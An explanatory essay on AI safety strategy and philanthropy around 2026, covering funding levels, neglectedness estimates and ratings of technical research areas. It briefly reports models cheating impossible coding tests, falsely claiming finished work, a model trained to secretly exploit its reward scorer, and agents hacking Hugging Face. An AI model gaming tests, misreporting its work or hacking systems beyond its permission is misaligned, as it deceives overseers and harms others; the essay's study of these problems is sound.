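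But Karnofsky also calls this the most dangerous option on the list. Until AI becomes an existential threat, a company's leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether they mean it. The essay discloses that Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president and owns large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

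The grant probably made little difference to the speed of AI development, because OpenAI soon raised far larger sums from Microsoft. The effect of the earlier warnings is harder to judge. Without them, Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, would still have had competitors eventually, but perhaps years later and with fewer talented people. The episode gives donors good reason to take seriously the risk that strengthening a developer will do harm, and to doubt that a board seat is enough to prevent it.

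### Measures that can partly succeed

The *Playbook* rejects an assumption common in early thinking, that safety required a complete solution such as a proof that a design was friendly. Karnofsky uses "plan" for situations where people fail by default and must achieve several difficult things to succeed. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grows, so instead of a plan, the essay recommends trying four measures and doing more of whatever works.

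| Measure | What a small success could do | What a large success could do | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Show convincingly that a model deceives its trainers, which would strengthen the case for caution | Provide a cheap method that works even on systems far more capable than people | AI may become too powerful too quickly |
| Standards and monitoring | Make leading companies more careful, even if the standard is voluntary and vague | Lead governments to adopt the standard and enforce it internationally | Careful companies slow down and reckless ones overtake them |
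| A careful AI company | Fund safety work and set an example | Gain a lead of several months and use it for automated safety research | The company may do great harm itself |
| Information security | Make it difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a powerful model | Little more than this | Theft may be impossible to prevent |

An invented example shows how much the two ways of thinking differ. Suppose a plan has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and fails unless all four work. Its chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Suppose instead that four independent measures each remove a fifth of the risk. Together they leave 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of it. If one measure fails, the other three still reduce the risk to about 51% of its original level.

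Ranking by neglectedness and tractability suits the second case, because any extra effort achieves something. Karnofsky thought standards and information security were getting too little attention in 2023, but advised most people to choose among the four by personal fit. The first case is closer to MIRI's view. If weak standards and half-working alignment methods can't stop a superintelligent system, combining them won't help much, and only a halt is worth campaigning for.

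No new experiment has settled which of these views is right. Karnofsky thinks aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be easy or extremely hard. Partial measures matter most if the difficulty is somewhere in between, so the *Playbook* is a reasonable guide for someone who is unsure how hard alignment is, but less useful to someone who already shares MIRI's pessimism.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

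80,000 Hours began with global health and later added factory farming and pandemics. It first ranked AI at the top in 2016, after a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than people had expected. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reports in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus has since shortened from 50 years away in 2020 to five.

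In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thinks AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that there is limited time to influence it before governments and companies settle on laws and norms. It kept its older articles online and continued to list some jobs unrelated to AI, but planned to do little or no research on such careers. It presented the change as a new way to pursue the same goal of doing the most good, whatever the cause.

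80,000 Hours acknowledges that the decision has drawbacks. Other problems become more neglected when a major adviser stops working on them, so the next person to give careers advice on nuclear weapons, for example, may do more good than before. One reader regretted losing a trusted organisation that could advise people whatever their starting point. It had spent 13 years building its reputation, and a new organisation could not replace it quickly. The reader would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, and pointed out that if AGI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours replied that it had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, and that a broader focus would also mean missed opportunities.

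This revision depends more directly on timelines than the other six. If AGI arrives around 2030, advice that moves people into AI work quickly is worth far more now than in 2035. If AGI takes several decades, 80,000 Hours will have given up some of its broad audience by acting more urgently than it needed to, and could have helped many of the same people into AI work later.

### The advice that survived

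The recommendation to build capacity survived all these changes. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Dafoe said much the same about governance research. Karnofsky expected governments to hire people who had experience with voluntary standards. 80,000 Hours planned to expand its headhunting during 2025. Bostrom had recommended capacity-building in 2014 because it was useful across many scenarios, and it has since been useful to people who later disagreed about almost everything else.

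Strategy work also remained a recommendation. The first of 80,000 Hours' four new goals was to better understand the biggest risks and how to reduce them, which is close to what Muehlhauser asked for in 2012. Differential progress still underlies much of the field's thinking, though MIRI now wants to stop capabilities research as well as outpace it. Interest in confining AI systems has also continued, in forms better suited to modern models.

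Shorter timelines affect which kinds of capacity are worth building. A doctoral programme that admits its first students in 2026 may produce few independent researchers before 2031, which would be too late if transformative AI arrives in 2030. A course that moves experienced engineers into safety work within six months would still give them more than three years to contribute before then.

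## How neglected is work on AI risk in 2026?

Much of the early advice assumed that hardly anyone worked on AI safety or funded it. This was still true when Wiblin (2017) rated the problem for 80,000 Hours in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*. Fewer than 100 people worked on it directly. Wiblin put annual funding at about $10 million, up from $3 million in 2015, while biomedical research received 26,000 times as much. That level of funding gave the problem a neglectedness score of 8 out of 12. Wiblin also guessed that doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%, which gave it a solvability score of 4 out of 8.

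Some individual grants are now much larger than that entire budget. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research.

### What philanthropists give

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and field-building, but exclude biosecurity, which received another $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

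A funding commitment can cover several years of work. Coefficient Giving staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting each grant entirely in the year it was approved would make 2026 look more crowded than it is, and the next two years less crowded than they will be.

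Other funders have grown too. The table gives rough estimates of their giving to AI safety, as of summer 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
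| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation for academic science | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | Open platform for fast grants | $6 million | $6 million |
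| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that now makes grants | $0 | $4 million |

The columns add up to about $540 million and $1.8 billion, but these totals include some money twice. For instance, Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, and another fund, AISTOF, makes some of its grants through Manifund. These overlaps are probably small, and the guesswork in the estimates matters more. Longview's $350 million is based on the assumption that it moves money as quickly in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from about $130 million in grants by the summer, and includes work that many people wouldn't call AI safety.

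Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 is $400 million in the table but $351 million in its own account because the two figures cover different sets of grants. The $400 million includes only the published grants of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally. The $351 million is for particular kinds of AI work.

A reasonable range for spending on AI risk work in 2026 is therefore $1 billion to $1.8 billion. Even the low end is more than twice what philanthropists spend on ending factory farming, which 80,000 Hours estimates at roughly $400 million a year. Climate philanthropy was much larger, at $6 billion to $10 billion in 2024.

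### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record for a new listing. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline.

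OpenAI already has a foundation, which owns 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. He compares this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

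Little of this money is likely to reach AI safety soon. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) notes that they haven't specified when or where the money will go. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

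The institutions also have other purposes. Anthropic suggests that its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, for example to help workers affected by AI. It plans to keep its safety research inside the company. One of the OpenAI Foundation's three programmes supports the life sciences and another supports civil society. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. The third programme, AI resilience, covers the safety of AI models, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Paul Christiano, who has spent years working on alignment, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

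Coefficient Giving, too, supports other causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces global health funding several times larger than Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2026, including $2 billion for malaria. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that a shortage of people who can evaluate grants could delay much of the new money for AI safety for years.

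The money could also disappear if AI companies lose much of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who pay for much of the existing field, are heavily invested in AI as well. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies has therefore come to depend on those companies' share prices. Another respondent was less worried, because AI would probably advance more slowly after a crash and safety funding would then matter less. That may be true of work on superhuman systems, but people would still use the existing models, and someone would still need to check them.

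If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expected to give in 2026. Anthropic's employees may be the quickest to give. The company matches their gifts, and Olson reports that roughly half of employees take part.

### Reworking the 2017 rating

If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of spending removes 1% of the risk, adding $1 million to $10 million is log₂(11/10) = 0.14 doublings and removes about 0.14% of the risk. Adding $1 million to $1 billion is log₂(1,001/1,000) = 0.0014 doublings and removes about 0.0014%, roughly a hundredth as much. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the neglectedness score falls from 8 at $10 million to 4 at $1 billion.

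This calculation assumes that a doubling achieves as much now as it did in 2017. The table shows how the result changes if a doubling achieves more.

| Total spending per year | Neglectedness score | Risk removed by $1 million, at 1% per doubling | At 5% per doubling | At 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8 | 0.14% | 0.69% | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 4 | 0.0014% | 0.0072% | 0.014% |
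| $1.8 billion | 3.5 | 0.0008% | 0.0040% | 0.0080% |

Even if each doubling of the budget now removes 10% of the risk, a million dollars achieves only about a tenth of what it did in 2017. A single doubling would have to remove nearly all the risk to make up fully for the larger budget, and hardly anyone believes it would.

Work on AI risk has probably become somewhat more tractable, since researchers can now run experiments on capable models and investigate real incidents. But in 2017 Wiblin expected rapid early progress because the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, and people have since had nine years to make them. If transformative AI is close, there is also less time for new research to be useful.

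The field's record offers a rough check on the 1% figure. Going from $10 million to $1 billion takes about 6.6 doublings, which at 1% each would have cut the risk by about 6%. Someone who thinks safety work has achieved much more than this would use a higher figure for the next doubling, and someone who thinks it has mostly helped AI companies sell better products would use a lower one. But it is too early to rely much on this check. About two thirds of what Coefficient Giving will have committed to AI safety from 2024 to 2026 dates from 2026, so most of that money has had little time to produce results.

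Importance may also have changed. Wiblin estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century. A donor who would have said 5% then and says 20% now should value removing 1% of the risk four times as highly. If the donor also thinks a doubling now removes 5% of the risk, the two changes together make up for a factor of 20. The extra million would then do about a fifth as much good as in 2017, when it was an exceptional bargain. On those assumptions, AI safety could still be one of the best places to give, but neglectedness would no longer be the main reason.

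### People are scarcer than money

The number of people working on AI risk seems to have grown at least tenfold since 2017, while funding grew a hundredfold. In a later profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Hilton counted about 300 people in 2022. 80,000 Hours now estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, though the definitions differ a little.

The field is less crowded by headcount than by budget. On 80,000 Hours' scale, 1,000 full-time staff score 6 for neglectedness, while $1 billion scores 4. If each doubling of resources removes 1% of the risk, one more worker removed about 0.014% of it when the field had 100 people, and removes about 0.0014% now that it has 1,000. Under the same assumption, a typical worker's contribution has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and a typical dollar's to a hundredth.

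The gap exists partly because safety work has become more expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to attract the best people. It also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Wiblin had already described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers in technical work in 2017, and far more money is available now. Judging by these figures, someone who could either do safety work well or donate part of a good salary would help more by doing the work.

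Both totals are tiny compared with the resources that go into building AI. Wiblin estimated that in 2017 the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up machine intelligence as on making it safe. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI chips and data centres, so the ratio is at least as high now, even though safety funding has grown a hundredfold. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, about five times the number of people working on alignment and control worldwide.

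The value of an extra dollar for safety depends on how much safety work already exists. Spending on AI development affects that value only indirectly, because faster development leaves less time for safety research and rich companies can outbid nonprofits for the people who could do it. The ratio of development spending to safety spending is therefore not proof that safety is neglected, though people often cite it as proof. The ratio is more relevant to differential progress, because safety knowledge has to keep up with a much larger effort to make AI more capable.

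### Do company safety teams count?

The philanthropic totals leave out what AI companies spend on safety. By 80,000 Hours' rule, a company's alignment team should count. But some of that team's work would probably happen even if nobody worried about catastrophe, since customers don't want a product that ignores their instructions. Anthropic says it does safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

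The effect of counting companies' safety spending depends on how much they spend and how much of it addresses catastrophic risk. Suppose companies spend $1 billion a year on safety (an invented figure), on top of $1 billion from philanthropists. If all of it counts, the total doubles and an extra dollar does half as much good. If only a fifth of it addresses catastrophic risk, the total is $1.2 billion and an extra dollar does about 17% less good. Either correction is smaller than the uncertainty about tractability.

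Company spending makes some kinds of safety work much less neglected than others. A donor who wants to make today's models follow instructions more reliably should assume that companies will pay for most of the useful work. But company money is a poor substitute for outside checks, because a company can't audit itself independently. After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. A philanthropic grant to Redwood pays for scrutiny that a larger safety team at OpenAI could not have provided.

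### Where the largest funder doesn't give

Most of the money in the field still comes from Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 total in the table of funders and more than half of the 2026 total. Small donors therefore tend to add the most where Coefficient Giving can't or won't give. It expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, so a rejection doesn't always mean the project is poor.

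Around the end of 2024, Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* listed the funding gaps left by Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The foundation had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, outreach to high-school students, and organisations in the rationality community, including MIRI. It was also underfunding technical nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them.

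Todd estimated that organisations in these gaps could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. Todd had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thought that these organisations had to clear a bar there 1.5 to 3 times as high as elsewhere. So a donor who funded the best of the rejected projects might do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures did with its weakest grants. This comparison measures neglect more directly than a budget does, though it depends on the judgement of a few people in one round. Gaps remained even though the fund gave away more than $19 million in that round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million.

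Some of those gaps have since narrowed. Coefficient Giving is now making some of its largest grants ever to technical research. Longview has a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic also supports work on the welfare of AI systems. But according to 80,000 Hours, many AI risks other than alignment and control each have only tens of people working on them. If 50 people work on one of these risks, an extra worker increases the effort by 2%, compared with 0.1% for alignment and control.

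Small projects may have become relatively more neglected as grants have grown. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants averaging about $1.8 million, while Manifund made 234 averaging about $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, is reorganising and may pay late. Todd suggested that small donors could act as "angel donors", who find promising new groups early and pass them on to a larger funder. Small donors also used to have an advantage in speed, but Coefficient Giving recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

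Most of the new philanthropic money can't go to election campaigns, because foundations can't contribute to them and Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving with its new fund's shares. Companies and individuals can fund campaigns, and Anthropic itself has donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy.

Donors can no longer assume that opponents of AI regulation will vastly outspend safety campaigns. The opponents' main super PAC, a type of American group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that by mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the latest quarter. Meanwhile, one new safety group announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million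 to support a single candidate, Scott Wiener. Safety campaigns are still small compared with the philanthropic budget.

Donors outside the United States can sometimes fund work that American donors can't. At the time of Todd's list, there were probably more than 20 AI think tanks in other countries, and many didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Todd therefore advised donors to look for groups in their own countries, such as CeSIA, which is trying to build the field in France. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was already a leading think tank on AI safety. Some opportunities in China are open only to Chinese citizens, so they could remain underfunded however much American philanthropists give.

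## Which technical safety research is worth adding to?

Technical safety research includes tests for knowledge of biological weapons, ways to secure data centres, and mathematical theories of how neural networks learn. Several researchers have rated the areas individually, because the field's total budget doesn't show where another million dollars would help most.

### Ratings from 2020 and 2022

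In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had spent two years writing a research agenda on extinction risk, scored ten areas from 0 to 10. The scores, which Critch calls entirely subjective, cover how much each area helps to prevent extinction or something equally bad, and how neglected it is. Six of the ten areas are:

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
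| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch worries more about many systems and institutions interacting in ways nobody controls than about one AI system disobeying its owner. On this view, research helps mainly by making future rules look reasonable. A company can resist a demand for explainable AI by calling it impossible, but that becomes harder once researchers have published a working method. Preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, scores only 1 because its most likely use is to help companies sell products sooner.

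Agent foundations scores 3 for direct help but 8 for what it teaches people about the problem. Critch illustrates why basic understanding matters with an operation that AI systems perform a million times. To be just 55% sure that none ends in disaster, people would need each one to have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe.

The forecasts are useful to anyone deciding which research area to train in. Critch doesn't combine the scores, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect ranks interpretability second of the ten areas for 2020 and joint fifth for 2030. Critch expected companies to invest in interpretability because they would struggle to develop products without it.

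Two years later, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated twelve areas in their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They gave each area one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | New area with promising early results |
| Aversion to gaining power | 3 | 3 | 2 | Only a handful of researchers, so easy first steps remain |
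| AI for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Needs no fundamental new research |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Experiments with many interacting agents were still very hard |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 | Large academic field, slow progress |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | Well funded, but had missed its own goals |

Transparency here is roughly what Critch calls interpretability, and the two lists differ on how neglected it was. Hendrycks and Woodside count everyone who wants to explain what a neural network does, including people who want doctors to trust medical AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on such work, with no solid results in Hendrycks and Woodside's view. A donor interested only in detecting deceptive models would have found far fewer people working on that.

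### The 2025 expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports ratings from 53 specialists. The team listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 people to take part, starting with researchers who had written important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, respondents chose the areas they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

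O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76. A selection shows the pattern:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
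| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 13 | Validating interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
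| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and the bottom of the list is mostly machine learning theory. Security engineering, including access control and protecting supply chains, scored high for importance but low for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it needs larger and longer programmes, perhaps paid for by governments.

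The survey has no separate rating for neglectedness. But its tractability statement concerns a fixed sum, so a careful respondent would already account for how much money an area receives. The tractability rating is therefore close to the merged factor dS/dR, the progress that an extra dollar buys.

The exact ranks mean little with so few respondents. Three people gave the top area a perfect 5 for importance. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 19.1 and its rank to joint fourth. Respondents also rated fields they had expertise in, knowing that funders would use the results. All but one rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong signal for funders, but people who have built careers in a field would probably rate it highly anyway.

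The definitions also affect the ranking. A threshold of 100 deaths includes many accidents far less severe than extinction, and a two-year limit counts against slow theoretical work. Experts disagreed most about building AI with provable safety properties. Some evidently thought it very promising, though the average doesn't show this.

### What the research can do so far

Hendrycks and Woodside said transparency researchers had failed to meet goals such as finding a function that somebody else had planted in a model. Auditors have since done something very similar. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while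 the fourth, which could only talk to it, did not.

This makes interpretability look more tractable than it did in 2022, though the successful teams used other methods too. They also knew there was something to find. A company checking a new model for hidden objectives doesn't know whether any exist, so it can't tell when to stop looking.

Researchers still can't reliably train models to be honest about their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These cases are easy to catch because the testers know no solution exists. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that models can also misbehave outside artificial tasks.

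### When a computer can check the answer

AI can greatly reduce the effort needed for research whose results a computer can check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing mathematical proofs about software is one of the best uses for language models, because a small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Programmers already look for bugs in these libraries by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing cannot cover every input. Claude turned the existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory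 error.

Anthropic's proofs for formally verifying existing software with AI run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4, though that proof covered much more than memory errors.

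A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. A messaging app could be proven free of memory errors and still send private messages to the wrong person. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Their point is sound, though they work for a company that sells verification services.

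The most direct benefit to AI safety is probably better security. The survey's respondents doubted that $10 million could do much for access control or supply chains, but they answered before AI could do this much of the proof work. However, none of these proofs shows that an AI model has good goals, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of good goals.

Cheaper research doesn't necessarily make the next dollar more valuable. Suppose AI lets every dollar in a $10 million field buy ten times as much work. The field advances as if its budget had doubled 3.3 times. But another $1 million is still a 10% increase, and with logarithmic returns it adds the same 0.14 doublings as before. An extra dollar gains value mainly when AI makes it affordable to do work that nobody could start before, such as verifying ordinary libraries. AI also lets donors buy some research labour directly,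 which helps a field with more money than skilled people.

### When nobody can check the answer

Researchers can't safely give a superintelligent system the chance to turn against people just to see whether it does. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could make these judgements badly even if it isn't trying to sabotage the research.

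One plan is to have each generation of AI agents help people assess whether the next generation is safe. As the agents improve, they take over more of the research. The plan can fail because individual findings are wrong, or because people combine correct findings badly.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that lets the model pass, its chance of passing them all is about 5%. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share such mistakes because they have the same training.

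Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to notice than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Some would be mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an AI agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the filename.

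People could train AI on research tasks they can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check. They could also make hard questions easier to judge, for example by having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a person. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress so far on making AI reliable at hard-to-check tasks.

Judgement may limit the speed of alignment research even if AI does everything else well. Suppose judgement takes up 30% of a project's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster. The project then takes 37% as long, so it speeds up only 2.7-fold. Extra money therefore does more if it funds people who can tell which experiments matter and what their results mean, as well as more experiments.

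### Research that also makes AI more capable

Critch thinks most alignment research does little for existential safety beyond educating people. If companies can make powerful systems do what customers want, they will release them sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Critics blame the safety researchers who helped develop RLHF for speeding up the race, because it made language models easier to sell.

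Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He sees RLHF as a basic version of methods the field needs, because the simplest plausible approaches to alignment have people judge what an AI does. Researchers couldn't test improvements such as debate until they had shown that training on expensive human judgements was practical. He also argues that RLHF added little to AI's commercial success at the time, since training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more important. Holding it back might only have hidden what models could do, leading to more sudden progress later.

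Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF weakens both the case against it and the case for it. If a company would have produced the same method a year later, safety researchers can take credit for only a year's worth of its benefits. His defence of RLHF depends heavily on how much the early start helped later alignment work. Christiano had also contributed to the research he was defending. Still, his claim that safety researchers account for a small part of AI progress is plausible, because so few people work on safety.

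How much a safety project can acceptably speed up AI development depends on how much extra time would reduce risk. Suppose each additional year of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A project that brings dangerous AI forward by a week then adds about 0.04 points of risk, so it is worth doing if its findings remove 0.1 points. If the same project brought dangerous AI forward by a month, it would add about 0.17 points and do more harm than good.

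Since nobody can measure these effects well, Hendrycks and Woodside prefer projects with little effect on capabilities. For example, they favour research on honesty, which means getting a model to state what it believes, over research on truthfulness, which also requires its beliefs to be accurate. Making a model's beliefs more accurate makes it more capable in general. This rule is sensible but not always easy to apply. One respondent worried that even research on forecasting which abilities will emerge, the survey's top-ranked area, could help developers make models more capable.

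### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Some research needs no donations because companies will pay for it. Critch's neglect scores for preference learning fit this pattern. They fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and Critch expected them to reach zero by 2030. RLHF, a form of preference learning, has since become the main alignment technique.

The argument is weaker for research that could delay a product. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may benefit from understating what its model can do if stronger models are subject to stricter rules. The developer then has less reason to look for abilities that a model hides during tests. Companies do some of this research anyway, but outsiders can publish unwelcome results more freely.

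Companies may also neglect approaches that won't help with their next few models. Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution, believes safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Its founders considered joining a company, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed outside partly because researchers in companies get drawn into urgent work on current systems.

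OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make AGI safe, and announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund started by the British government's AI Security Institute. The fund supports 60 projects and has raised £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. So companies sometimes pay even for independent research, though a donor shouldn't count on them to support work that might show their products are unsafe.

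### A $160 million bet on theory

The largest current test of these arguments is Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It will spend much of the money on AI that helps with proofs and experiments, but it won't train large models.

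Resolution argues that before anyone trains a superintelligent system, there should be reasons to expect it to be safe. One approach is to prove that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour rare if training continues for long enough. Another is to develop a better theory of how neural networks learn. Resolution predicts that these approaches will support each other. A proof that debate leads to safe behaviour is useless if real training never reaches that behaviour, and learning theory could help show whether it does.

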